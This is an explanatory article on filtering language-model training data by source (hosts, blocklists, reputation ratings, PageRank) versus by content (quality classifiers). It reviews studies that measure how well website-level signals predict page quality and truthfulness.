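# Filtering language model training data by who wrote it or by what it says

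## What it means to filter by source and by content

A large language model learns by predicting the next word in a corpus, a body of text trillions of words long. Most of that text comes from the public web, and much of the web is poor training material, such as spam, shop listings, cookie notices, pornography and duplicate articles. So developers discard most of what they collect before training starts.

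Developers can filter a language model's training data by source or by content. A source filter keeps or drops a text based on where it came from, such as a website, publisher, account or person, while a content filter uses only the words of the text, regardless of who wrote them. For example, a newspaper editor who discards any letter from a known crank without opening it is filtering by source, and a colleague who reads every letter before deciding is filtering by content.

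Filtering by source can fail when someone writes under another person's name, and filtering by content can let through text that is fluent but false. How much either weakness matters for a language model depends partly on how developers put the corpus together.

### From crawl to corpus

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released its Olmo 3 models along with the training data, the code and a count of what each cleaning step removed. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe the whole process in *Olmo 3*.

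Common Crawl, a non-profit that keeps a public archive of web pages, runs a program that follows links and saves what it finds. The program cannot fetch every page, and Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, a study from the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that it chooses mainly by harmonic centrality. A host (one website address, such as en.wikipedia.org) scores higher on this measure when fewer links separate it from the other hosts on the web. Well-connected hosts are therefore more likely to enter the archive, so some selection by source happens before any model developer makes a decision.

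The Olmo 3 team took 104 releases of the archive, from mid-2013 to the end of 2024, and worked through them in this order:

| Step | What the team did | Documents | Looks at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Took Common Crawl's pages | 252.6 billion | Source |
| Text extraction | Stripped the page code, kept the readable text | no removals | Neither |
| Blocklist | Dropped pages with banned web addresses | −2.3 billion (0.9%) | Source |
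| Length rules | Dropped very short and very long pages | −103.4 billion (40.4%) | Words |
| Symbol rules | Dropped pages with too few letters and digits | −56.5 billion (22.1%) | Words |
| Repetition rules | Dropped pages that repeat themselves | −32.1 billion (12.5%) | Words |
| Line cleaning | Cut stock phrases such as "items in cart", then dropped gutted pages | −7.1 billion (2.8%) | Words |
| Language identification | Kept English | −6.2 billion (2.4%) | Words |
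| Sentence rules | Dropped pages with many suspect sentences | −9.3 billion (3.7%) | Words |
| *After the rules* | | *38.7 billion* | |
| Exact copies | Kept one copy of each text | 12.8 billion left | Words |
| Near-duplicates | Kept one of each cluster | 9.8 billion left | Words |
| Repeated passages | Cut long strings that recur across pages | 9.7 billion left | Words |
| Classifiers | Sorted pages by topic and quality | no removals yet | Words |
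| Mixing | Set how much of each group to use, added named collections | 5.93 trillion tokens | Both |

(A token is a word or a piece of one.)

The blocklist accounts for about 1% of the pages that the rules removed. Rules based on crude properties of the text, above all its length, removed nearly all the rest. The blocklist also took the least computing time, under 2% of the total at this stage, compared with about a quarter for running the classifiers, because a program can look up an address without opening the page. This step does not filter purely by source, because the lists include banned words and fragments of words. A page on any host can therefore be removed if its address contains an obscene string.

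Removing duplicates affects which source a text appears to have. The team treated two documents as near-duplicates when the short word sequences they shared made up about 80% of all the sequences found in either. A typical pair is one article on two websites with different headers and footers. The team kept an arbitrary copy among exact duplicates and the most recently crawled among near-duplicates, so the source name that survived was incidental. The team applied the blocklist before removing duplicates, so it removed only the copies on listed sites. An identical copy on an unlisted site went through to the next step under that site's name.

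The quality classifier is a small model that scores a page by how closely it resembles examples developers chose as good. For Olmo 3, the team used these scores to divide each of 24 topics into 20 tiers, giving 480 groups, and drew more heavily on the upper tiers. One illustrative setting drops the bottom 40% of a topic and includes the top 5% seven times. The team also trained many small models on different mixtures to find good proportions, or mixture weights, for topics and collections.

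The Olmo 3 team selected by source again at the mixing stage, this time to include text. It added academic PDFs from a crawl that started from academic sites and paper repositories, computer code from GitHub, papers from the preprint server arXiv, and Wikipedia with its sister project Wikibooks. These collections supply about 21% of the training tokens. The team chose them by source, though content filters also pruned most of them. Across Olmo 3's data, selecting by source served far more to include text than to exclude it.

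### Page, host, publisher, account, person

"Source" can mean at least five things, and anyone building a filter has to choose one. A page is a single document at a single address. A host is the website address that many pages share. A publisher is the organisation that runs one or more hosts. An account is a login someone uses to post, and a person is the human who wrote the words.

In an invented example, a regional newspaper called the Harbour Courier publishes an article on its website praising a new type of flood barrier. The byline names Dana Whitlock, guest contributor. Whitlock is a hydraulic engineer who has published many sound papers and has a consulting contract with the barrier's manufacturer. A marketing agency uploaded the article through a login that the newspaper gives to outside contributors, and the same login has been used to post forty advertisements for mattresses and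 online casinos. The Courier belongs to a media group that also runs a coupon site.

A filter by host keeps the article, because the Courier is a real newspaper with decades of reporting behind it. A filter by publisher may drop it, if someone has marked down the whole group because of the coupons. A filter by account drops it because of the account's history alone. A filter by author would keep it because of Whitlock's publications, but Whitlock's contract would make that decision doubtful. A rule about single pages might drop it because its address contains "partner-content", or keep it because readers recommended the link. The text is the same in every case, so a content filter would give the same verdict, right or wrong, wherever the article appeared.

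In practice, developers usually filter by host because every crawled page comes with its address. Identifying the publisher requires ownership records, and identifying the account requires data that often only the website holds. A byline may be missing, shared or false. However, the host is the least suitable unit for large platforms. Reddit puts millions of writers under one address, so judging reddit.com as a whole does not assess any individual writer.

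### Provenance and reputation

Information about a source can be of two kinds, provenance and reputation. Provenance is the record of where a text came from and who handled it. It is a matter of fact, since the agency either uploaded Whitlock's article or did not, even if nobody outside the newspaper can find out. Reputation is a score that somebody gives to a source. It is a judgement, so two careful people with the same facts can disagree about it.

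A filter can select text by its source alone. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes a corpus that admits web text only if it is in the public domain or under an open licence. Its compilers searched 52 Common Crawl releases for pages that display one of three Creative Commons licences. They then checked by hand the 1,000 domains that contributed the most text and kept 537. They could not confirm that the licence covered all of the text on the others, because a licence notice may apply only to an embedded picture or to part of the site. The automated search was therefore wrong or unclear about nearly half of the largest domains, which shows that a fact about a source can be easier to define than to establish.

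A source's reputation can come from links, votes, expert ratings or its past texts. PageRank, the measure that Google's founders devised, gives a page a high score when other high-scoring pages link to it, and TrustRank starts from a hand-picked set of trusted sites and passes trust along their links. Votes include those that Reddit users cast on each other's posts. Expert ratings are usually lists of websites sorted into categories. A developer can also score a few pages from a host and assume that the rest are similar. This last kind of reputation is an average of a content filter's scores for a website, so filtering by source and filtering by content can overlap.

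A source's reputation is also evidence only of what that reputation measured. Links measure prominence, and Reddit users may upvote a post because it is funny.

### Classifiers that have learned a reputation

The kind of filtering that most blurs source and content began with that Reddit vote. In 2019 OpenAI wanted a large and varied corpus for its model GPT-2, but found too much of Common Crawl unintelligible. Paying people to sift the web would have cost too much, so Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, relied on choices Reddit users had already made. They collected every page linked from a Reddit post with at least 3 "karma", Reddit's tally of votes. They took this score as a sign that users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The rule yielded 45 million links, which cleaning and deduplication reduced to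 slightly over 8 million documents, a dataset OpenAI called WebText.

That is a source filter applied to individual pages, since it uses the score of the link and not the text of the page. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea in OpenWebText2, a more recent, open version that also uses net votes as a proxy for link quality.

But the vote rule can only find pages that somebody posted on Reddit. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes how OpenAI got past this limit. The company trained a classifier to tell text from trusted collections (WebText, Wikipedia and books) from raw Common Crawl. It then used the classifier to filter Common Crawl, keeping mainly the pages that resembled the trusted ones, along with some low-scoring pages chosen at random. The filtering cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, a little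 over 1% of the original size.

What such a classifier computes is clearest in a reconstruction. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilds the GPT-3 filter as a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x records whether a particular word or short word sequence appears in the page, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The good examples were 240 million words drawn equally from Wikipedia, a collection of books and an open copy of WebText. The bad examples were 240 million random words of Common Crawl. The classifier correctly classified about 92% of cases on text not used in training.

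Each page was labeled good or bad based on the collection it came from, and nobody judged the pages individually. So p, which developers use as a quality score, estimates the probability that a page comes from a trusted source, given only its words.

The choice of trusted collection therefore matters. *AboutMe* (2024) examines several such classifiers that share a design and a set of bad examples but take their good examples from OpenWebText2, Wikipedia, or the pages that Wikipedia cites. They also differ in whose writing they remove. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, measured how the choice affects a finished model. They built one classifier per trusted collection, kept the 10% of pages that each classifier scored highest, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. Their main score averages 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect record.

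| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and r/ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions with model answers. ExplainLikeImFive is a section of Reddit where people ask for simple explanations, and Li and colleagues used its high-scoring posts. Reddit votes therefore helped select the examples behind both the best and the worst row of the table, which are six points apart. This gap suggests that the votes themselves matter less than the form of the winning examples, a question followed by a clear answer, which the tests probably reward. The experiment cannot settle this because the comparison does not test the Reddit posts and OpenHermes separately, and Li and colleagues lacked the computing power to explore how much scores vary between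 repeated runs.

Olmo 3 reused this method. Its classifier was also trained on OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive, with the addition of two collections of chatbot conversations, one of them made up of logs of people using ChatGPT. Another language model is now the trusted source for much of what the classifier prefers.

A classifier that has learned the style of a trusted source is likely to give higher scores to text from other sources that imitates that style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 web pages. They instructed a language model to rewrite each page in the style of a Wikipedia article without changing the information, then scored both versions with three widely used classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 5, the average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 for the most robust classifier and from 1.17 to 1.60 for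 the least robust. With a threshold of 3, between 5% and just over 7% of the rewritten pages passed even though their originals had scored 2 or less. Average scores rose in all 26 subject areas they examined with one of the classifiers.

These three classifiers were trained on large language models' ratings of the educational value of sample pages, not on a list of trusted sites, so they can favor Wikipedia's style even if nobody chose Wikipedia as a source. Some of the rise in scores may be deserved, since a rewrite can make a muddled page easier to learn from. But when students rated 100 pages by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below the language model's. Those pages were chosen because rewriting changed their scores most, so the gap is probably larger than it would be for ordinary pages.

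### What developers do by source now

Recent pipelines that openly filter by source mostly use blocklists. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed websites likely to hold unsafe content or large amounts of personal data, domains ranked as harmful under Meta's own safety standards, and known adult sites. The ranking is an expert reputation, and the paper does not detail the standards behind it. Meta also filtered by content, counting "dirty words" to catch adult sites that the lists had missed. It also experimented with a classifier that estimates whether Wikipedia would cite a text, which is a learned reputation of the kind just described.

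Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used a ready-made list to filter training data for the German model ELMOD, from the Fraunhofer research organisation. They dropped every address on the UT1 list, published by the university Toulouse Capitole, which sorts websites into categories such as adult content, advertising, malware, phishing and fake news. Whether a site distributes malware is close to a matter of fact, but whether it counts as fake news is a judgement, and the fake news category is the one relevant to state propaganda.

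Gold and colleagues give counts for one crawl release, in which rules about lines and whole documents first cut 19.2 million German pages to 3.7 million. The UT1 list then removed about 43,000 of the remaining pages, or 1.1%. The blocklist in Olmo 3 removed a similar share, although it ran before the other rules and the UT1 list ran after most of them. A 1% cut can still remove much of the material on a subject that only a few websites cover.

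Ostendorff reviewed how developers select web text and found that the usual quality signals measure only the text itself. The exceptions in production pipelines are blocklists of domains and starting sets of pages that people chose socially, as Reddit's voters did for WebText. Gold and colleagues describe how developers moved over time from admitting a list of good sources to scoring everything in a crawl. Both accounts cover only pipelines that developers have made public. As Li and colleagues note, the makers of many leading models describe their training data only in outline, so any of them could be using a private reputation score for websites.

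## How well a website predicts the quality of its pages

A filter that works by host keeps or removes all of a website's pages together, so it makes more mistakes when the pages vary more in quality. Ostendorff's study of Common Crawl measures how much they vary.

### Variation between hosts and within them

Ostendorff randomly sampled 224 archive files from Common Crawl's February and March 2024 release, about 0.25% of that release, and kept only hosts with at least three pages in the sample. That left 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts. Ten classifiers scored every document, and "quality" in this study means only such a score. Six classifiers estimate how useful a text is for training a language model, and four estimate how well it fits a topic such as science or medicine.

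Scores vary because some hosts have higher averages than others, and also because pages on one host differ among themselves. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance that lies between hosts:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

Here σ²_between is the variance of the hosts' averages, and σ²_within is the variance of pages around their own host's average. An ICC of 1 would mean that all pages on a host have the same score, and an ICC of 0 would mean that knowing the host does not help predict a page's score. The ten classifiers gave values from 0.43 to 0.62, so roughly half of the variation in scores is between hosts and the rest is between pages on the same host.

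Suppose the ICC is 0.5 and the standard deviation of all page scores is 1, and assume for simplicity that scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) both across hosts and within them. The variance within a host is then 0.5, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. Scores on a single host are therefore spread about 71% as widely as scores across the whole web.

If a host's average is one standard deviation above the mean of all pages, about 8% of its pages fall below that overall mean. Those pages score more than 1/0.71, or about 1.41, within-host standard deviations under the host's own average. If the host's average is only half a standard deviation above the overall mean, about 24% of its pages fall below the overall mean. Under the same assumptions, only about 8% of hosts average at least one standard deviation above the overall mean.

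The same arithmetic applies to a simple source filter that keeps every host with an above-average mean and drops the others. A quarter of the pages it kept would be below average. It would also remove a quarter of all the above-average pages on the web, because their hosts have below-average means. Both shares would be 27% at the lower end of Ostendorff's range and 21% at the upper end.

Real scores are more lopsided than a bell curve. On one of the ten classifiers, which Li and colleagues trained on OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive, English-language hosts average 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the median English host scores about 0.001, so a small number of hosts account for most of the average. The median non-English host scores 0.29. Most hosts publish mainly in one language, so some of the variation between hosts probably reflects language, and ranking hosts by their scores would partly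 sort them by language.

Which hosts count as good also depends on the classifier. Ostendorff compared classifiers on 462,494 documents using rank correlation, which ranges from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. The correlation between Li and colleagues' classifier and a quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron project was −0.46. Language probably explains part of that disagreement too, but two developers who each removed "low-quality hosts" from this sample could end up with very different corpora.

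### How many pages it takes to judge a host

A developer who reads only a few pages from a host may happen to get its best or its worst. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average over m pages, meaning the share of the variation in such averages that comes from real differences between hosts and not from the luck of the draw:

reliability = m × ICC / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

With an ICC of 0.5, the average quality of a host's pages has a reliability of 0.5 when it is based on one page, 0.75 with three pages, 0.83 with five and 0.91 with ten. The square root of the reliability is the highest correlation that any other measure of a host, such as its centrality, could have with these averages. For five pages, roughly the number per host in Ostendorff's sample, that maximum is about 0.91.

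Ostendorff also tested the prediction directly. For each host, he compared the share of good pages (those scoring above 0.5) in a small sample with the share among the host's remaining pages. The rank correlation was 0.53 with three sampled pages and 0.57 with five, and it levelled off at 15 to 20 pages. These figures are much lower than the formula predicts, probably partly because the test counts pages above a threshold instead of averaging their scores. A sample of three pages can contain only zero to three good ones, so many hosts tie.

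Even so, a moderate correlation can save a crawler many fetches. Under a policy that Ostendorff calls sample-then-deepen, the crawler fetches three pages from every host, scores them, and uses its remaining fetches on the hosts with the best samples. He simulated this on pages that Common Crawl had already collected. When the limit on total fetches was low, the policy found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the limit rose, since a crawler that can fetch most pages will find most of the good ones in any order. The policy did almost as well as an ideal crawler that knew each host's true share of good pages in advance.

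Ostendorff simulated the policy, but did not run a live crawler or train a model on the pages it selected. The test of small samples covered only hosts with at least 10 pages in one dataset and at least 30 in another, so it provides little evidence about the many hosts with fewer pages.

Ostendorff used the same reasoning to estimate how many good pages Common Crawl misses. Common Crawl lists many more addresses than it fetches. He assumed that the unfetched pages on each host are as good as the fetched ones, but did not fetch them to check. On that assumption, the early 2024 release left out about 58 million good pages, 62% of them on 6.5% of hosts. News publishers and scholarly repositories were the most common among the hosts he could categorise.

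Sample-then-deepen bases a host's reputation entirely on a classifier's scores for three pages, so the classifier's errors also affect pages it has never scored. Ostendorff warns that the policy could reduce the share of languages, regions and kinds of text that classifiers underrate, and that a crawler could miss a host's useful pages because the first three scored badly. The method is most useful before a crawl, because once developers have a page's text, they can score it directly.

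### Predicting how experts rate a website

A page can score well on all ten of these classifiers and still be false, because they measure how closely a text resembles useful training material, not whether it is true. Most of what researchers know about the truthfulness of whole websites comes from organisations that rate news outlets, and these have rated only a tiny part of the web.

In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such ratings for websites that nobody has rated. They used Common Crawl to build monthly maps of the web. Each map covers more than 40 million websites and includes the text of their pages and about a billion links between the sites. They tested their models on the three maps from October to December 2024, around the US elections.

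For news websites, the target was a score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 sites. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) created these scores by combining ratings from six expert sources. At one source, Ad Fontes Media, at least three analysts with differing political views rate individual articles, while another, a group of eight professional fact-checkers, rated how much they trusted each of 60 websites. The combined score therefore mixes judgements about articles with general impressions of trust.

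Kondrup and colleagues measured the average distance between the predicted and the expert score. These are the results for December 2024:

| What the prediction used | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same guess for every site) | 0.167 |
| The site's name, given to GPT-5-mini | 0.162 |
| Simple statistics about links | 0.145 |
| The network of links | 0.128 |
| The site's text | 0.118 |
| Text and links, one month | 0.111 |
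| Text and links, averaged over three months | 0.107 |

The paper's main result is a fall in error from 0.162 to 0.107. The starting point is weak, since GPT-5-mini did barely better with the names than a constant guess. The link statistics, with an error of 0.145, are a fairer comparison. Text alone achieved about four-fifths of the total improvement over the constant guess, so most of what these models could learn about a site's reputation was already in its text. The best model was still badly wrong about some sites, with a largest error of 0.515, more than half the scale.

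For a simpler yes-or-no task, Kondrup and colleagues gathered labels for 662,575 websites from eight existing lists. Always giving the same answer scores 53%, a model using link statistics scored 56%, and one using both text and links scored 85%. But about 650,000 of the labels come from collections of phishing sites and their legitimate counterparts, and fewer than 5,000 come from lists concerned with misinformation, so the 85% mainly measures how well the model detects fraud. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full set, worse than a constant answer. Learning to tell honest news sites from dishonest ones apparently did not teach it to recognise phishing sites. The small number of labels cannot fully explain the low score, because a model trained on an even smaller set, based on Wikipedia's assessments of sources, scored 66%.

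Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, started from individual articles. They took 25,141 articles from 300 websites: 100 that Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news outlets, rates low in credibility, 100 medium and 100 high. They treated this one organisation's ratings as correct. They then gave each article, without its source, to a language model, Llama 3.3, which checked it against Google search results and judged whether it was propaganda, whether it was politically biased and whether its headline was deceptive.

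The team then combined the verdicts for each website, giving more weight to recent articles:

weight = 1 / (year of the site's newest article − year of this article + 1)

An article from the same year as the newest one has a weight of 1, and one from nine years earlier has a weight of 0.1. A decision tree, which is a short series of threshold questions, converted the weighted shares into a rating of low, medium or high. Its ratings matched those of Media Bias/Fact Check for 88.4% of websites, and for 83.4% without the weights. GPT-5.5's ratings matched for 58.9% when it was given the site's name and up to five of its articles. This comparison favors the new method, because the tree was trained on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings and could use every available article.

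Eldifrawi and colleagues examined 11 mistakes from one round of testing, and all were on websites with fewer than eight articles. One was Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check rates low. The dataset held only one Fox News article, which Llama 3.3 classified as factual and unbiased, and the tree predicted high credibility. That prediction got the website's rating wrong, but a developer filtering a corpus has to decide whether to keep the article, and a filter that used the website's rating would have removed an article that passed Llama 3.3's checks.

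### From a website's rating to the truth of an article

Both of these studies predict a website's rating. A source filter relies on the opposite inference, from the website's rating to what is on the page, and a good result in one direction does not guarantee a good result in the other. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a study of misinformation detectors, distinguishes labels for single claims, for whole articles and for publishers. Publisher labels take the least work to collect because there are few publishers, but an article may not fit its publisher's label. An article can also contain many true statements and one blatant lie.

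A website's rating does not establish the quality of each of its pages. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists review news websites, scores each site from 0 to 100 and treats 60 as the minimum for reliability. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* lists the nine criteria NewsGuard used at the time of the study. One is that the site does not "repeatedly" publish false content, which allows for an occasional false story. Others concern whether the site discloses its owners, labels its advertising and names its writers. A website can lose points on all of these disclosure criteria and still publish an accurate report.

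Broniatowski, Kerchner and colleagues (2020), in *Twitter and Facebook posts about COVID-19*, tested how well website ratings predict false claims. They took posts from March to May 2020, sorted the linked websites using scores from NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, and coded 3,000 posts by hand. Of the posts linking to "not credible" websites, 24% contained a false claim, compared with 10% of the whole sample, which implies a rate of about 7% for the other posts. A false claim was therefore more than three times as likely in a post linking to a "not credible" website. But about three-quarters of the posts linking to those websites contained no false claim, so removing them all would have discarded mostly posts without one, and would still have missed 158 of the 303 posts with false claims. The sample was deliberately chosen to cover different kinds of source, so these proportions do not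 describe the platforms as a whole, and a post may differ from the page it links to.

Mainstream and misinformation websites also overlap in how accurate their headlines seem. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) compares 1,000 articles from 20 websites of each kind by how accurate people thought their headlines were. People rated mainstream headlines higher on average, but they rated many headlines from misinformation sites above many from mainstream ones. These ratings measure only plausibility, since a false headline can sound accurate.

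However, *Identifying Misinformation from Website Screenshots* (2021) cites two earlier studies that trained detectors on labels for whole websites and tested them on labels for single articles, with negligible loss of accuracy. It attributes this to a strong correlation between the two kinds of label. These findings do not really conflict with the results from Broniatowski and colleagues. A detector learns from thousands of examples, so wrong labels can partly cancel out, and it then assesses each new article individually, whereas a source filter applies the website's label directly and misclassifies every article that doesn't fit it.

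Even a perfect fact-check of each article would not catch true stories that mislead. *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news* (Goel, Green and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Washington Post headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true because most Americans had been vaccinated. If 90% of people are vaccinated and the vaccine cuts the risk of death by 80%, vaccinated people still account for about 64% of deaths. People who also shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable websites shared the story disproportionately, and the newspaper later changed the headline.

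Goel and colleagues examined news links that a panel of US Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. They identified mainstream articles that the same users tended to share along with fake news, and compared them with other articles from the same outlets. Software searched both groups for simple statements of who does what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people", that recur in fake news or appear in claims that fact-checkers have rejected. The articles shared along with fake news contained an average of 0.94 such statements, compared with 0.58 in the other articles.

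All of these articles come from mainstream outlets, so a filter based on NewsGuard's list of sites that regularly publish falsehoods would keep both groups. But the difference is modest, and Goel and colleagues regard the 0.58 as background noise from ordinary shared vocabulary. The software also does not establish that an article is misleading. It is also unclear what a content filter should do with the Washington Post story, since its facts are right and the harm depends on how people use them.

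Such stories can have a large effect on readers. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how vaccine-related links on Facebook changed people's intention to get vaccinated. CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts* reports an estimated drop of 2.28 percentage points per user from sceptical content that fact-checkers had not flagged, compared with 0.05 points from content they had flagged. Flagged stories were more persuasive to those who saw them, but far fewer people did. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) attributes the harm to mainstream outlets. The 46-fold gap comes from the number of views, so it does not carry over to a language model's corpus. An article's influence on a model depends more on how many copies survive deduplication and on the mixture weight of the group it belongs to.

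Judging articles one by one would avoid many of the errors of website ratings, but it is slow and expensive. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, had six professional fact-checkers assess each news story because they needed verdicts within days of publication. They note that fact-checkers never examine most false narratives. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of recommendations on X, still labels posts by the publisher they link to, because no verdict on a claim exists when the platform first recommends it.

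Publisher labels are also incomplete. In the study of X, they covered about 2.2% of the records. Broniatowski and colleagues found ratings for 2% of the websites in their data, but those websites were popular and received 48% of the links that led off the platforms. They also found that many non-Western websites, especially African ones, had no rating. Coverage is even lower in CrediBench's December 2024 map of a web crawl, where the 11,520 expert-rated news sites make up about 0.03% of the 45 million websites. A developer who filters a crawl by expert rating must therefore decide what to do with the unrated sites.

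## Training runs that choose websites by popularity

Experts have rated only a tiny part of the web, but anyone with data on the links between websites can work out how popular almost any website is. If popular websites had better training text, a developer could filter a crawl without analyzing the text. Several teams have tested this idea by training models on text chosen by popularity and comparing them with models trained on other text.

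### Measuring popularity from links

The simplest measure of popularity is the number of links that point to a page or host. PageRank also gives more weight to links from high-scoring hosts. Harmonic centrality, which guides Common Crawl's crawler, gives a host 1 point for every host that links to it directly, 1/2 for every host two links away, 1/3 for every host three links away, and so on.

Betweenness centrality measures how often a host lies on the route between other hosts:

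betweenness(v) = Σ (number of shortest paths from s to t through v) / (number of all shortest paths from s to t)

The sum runs over all pairs of other hosts s and t. Suppose hosts A and B link only to a directory, and the directory links to hosts C and D. The four routes from A or B to C or D all pass through the directory, so its betweenness is 4. If A could also reach C through another host in the same number of steps, that pair would add only 1/2, and the directory's betweenness would fall to 3.5. A host with few incoming links can therefore have high betweenness if it connects parts of the web that have few other routes between them.

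### Filtering by PageRank

Li and colleagues also tested PageRank in their project comparing classifiers. They started from a pool of English web pages that had already passed rules against spam and repetition. They gave each page the PageRank of its host and divided the pool into five bands by PageRank. They then trained a separate model with 1.4 billion parameters on 28.8 billion tokens from each band, and another on a sample from all five. They scored each model by the same 22-test average as before, in which guessing earns 0.

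| Training text | Score |
|---|---|
| Sample of all five bands | 27.8 |
| Band 1 (highest PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Band 2 | 27.3 |
| Band 3 | 26.6 |
| Band 4 | 26.3 |
| Band 5 | 27.1 |

The model trained on the most popular fifth of the pool scored worst, and no band did as well as the mixture of all five. Li and colleagues trained each model once, so some of these differences are luck. The five band scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, which includes any real differences between the bands, so luck alone probably moves a score by about half a point or less. That makes the order of the bands hard to interpret, but the top band's shortfall of 1.7 points against the mixture is too large to dismiss easily. The bands average 26.7, about a point below the mixture, which suggests that a model gains something from the variety.

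The team also compared the top PageRank band with filters that read the text, using models of the same size:

| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 30.2 |
| Small language model's confidence in the words of the page | 29.2 |
| How predictable the page is to a small language model | 29.0 |
| Language model's answer to whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
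| None | 27.5 |
| Classifier based on a numerical summary of the page's meaning | 27.2 |
| Removal of pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Top 20% by PageRank | 26.1 |

(The unfiltered pool has a slightly different score here than in the test of bands, which is another hint of the size of the noise.)

Filtering pages by their content does not always help. Two of these methods did no better than the unfiltered pool, but the best one beat it by 2.7 points, several times the likely noise. That classifier was trained partly on answers that Reddit users had voted for, so votes on individual answers helped to produce a useful filter, while links to whole hosts did not work as a filter.

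### Following links during the crawl

Popularity can also affect a corpus earlier, when a crawler decides which pages to fetch. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) simulated this in *Craw4LLM*, using 900 million English pages from a commercial search engine's index. Each simulated crawler started from 10,000 random addresses and followed links until it had collected 20 million pages.

The crawlers differed only in how they chose which discovered pages to collect next. One chose the pages with the most incoming links, another chose at random, and a third chose the pages that scored highest on Li and colleagues' best classifier. The team trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection for 32.9 billion tokens. To estimate the best attainable result, they trained another model on pages from the top-scoring 10% of the whole dataset.

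The classifier-guided crawl reached 95.3% of the best attainable score, the random crawl 78.1% and the link-guided crawl 69.5%. Choosing the most-linked pages was therefore worse than choosing pages at random. Across a sample of pages, Ostendorff reports a rank correlation of about −0.11 between the number of incoming links and the classifier's score. Heavily linked pages thus scored slightly lower on average, which helps explain the link-guided crawl's result.

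A content filter can undo much of the damage if the crawler fetches more pages than the training run needs. When the random and link-guided crawlers each fetched 40 million pages and the classifier picked the best 20 million, the random crawler reached 87.7% and the link-guided one 83.3%. Yu and colleagues also let both crawlers fetch 80 million pages. The random crawler's lead in raw accuracy, averaged over all 23 tests, was 1.4 percentage points with 20 million pages, 0.9 with 40 million and 0.2 with 80 million. By extrapolation, the link-guided crawler would have to fetch 96 million pages to match the classifier-guided crawler's 20 million. The actual saving is smaller, because the classifier-guided crawler has to download a page before it can score it. Counting those downloads, it needed about 48% as many pages as the link-guided crawler.

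Yu and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their simulation favored the link-guided crawler by giving it each page's link count from the whole dataset. A real crawler could count only the links it had found so far.

Links were still useful for finding good text, because pages that scored well on the classifier tended to link to other pages that scored well. The classifier-guided crawler could therefore follow links from high-scoring pages, and the quality of the linking page mattered more than the number of links.

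Both experiments used pages that had already passed cleaning rules or been chosen for a search engine's index, so they test whether popularity adds anything to that selection. Popularity may be more useful against outright spam. Ostendorff cites a 2007 study in which features of the link network identified spam better than the text alone.

### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, report a more favorable result for link data, although they did not simply prefer popular hosts. They expected a model to learn patterns common to many subjects from well-connected hosts, and specialised knowledge from poorly connected ones. They calculated betweenness for 13.9 million hosts, with Facebook, Google and YouTube near the top and a dance-film company and a personal writing blog near the bottom.

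The team then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion tokens from a cleaned version of Li and colleagues' pool. The scores below are plain averages of accuracy on 23 tests, without the adjustment for guessing, so they can't be compared with those in the earlier tables.

| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Uniform sample | 39.8 |
| Top hosts on a stand-in for PageRank | 39.6 |
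| Hosts with the highest betweenness | 39.4 |
| Hosts with the lowest betweenness | 40.0 |
| Half highest, half lowest betweenness | 41.4 |
| Pages with the highest classifier scores | 42.3 |
| Half-and-half mixture combined with classifier scores | 43.8 |

Central hosts alone did slightly worse than a uniform sample, as in the earlier experiments. The gain of 1.6 points appeared only when half of the text came from the least connected hosts. Even at face value, then, the result supports balancing popular and obscure websites and gives no reason to remove the obscure ones. The classifier alone also beat the half-and-half mixture, and it accounts for 2.5 of the 4.0 points separating the combined method from uniform sampling. (A mixture chosen by topic and format scored 42.1.)

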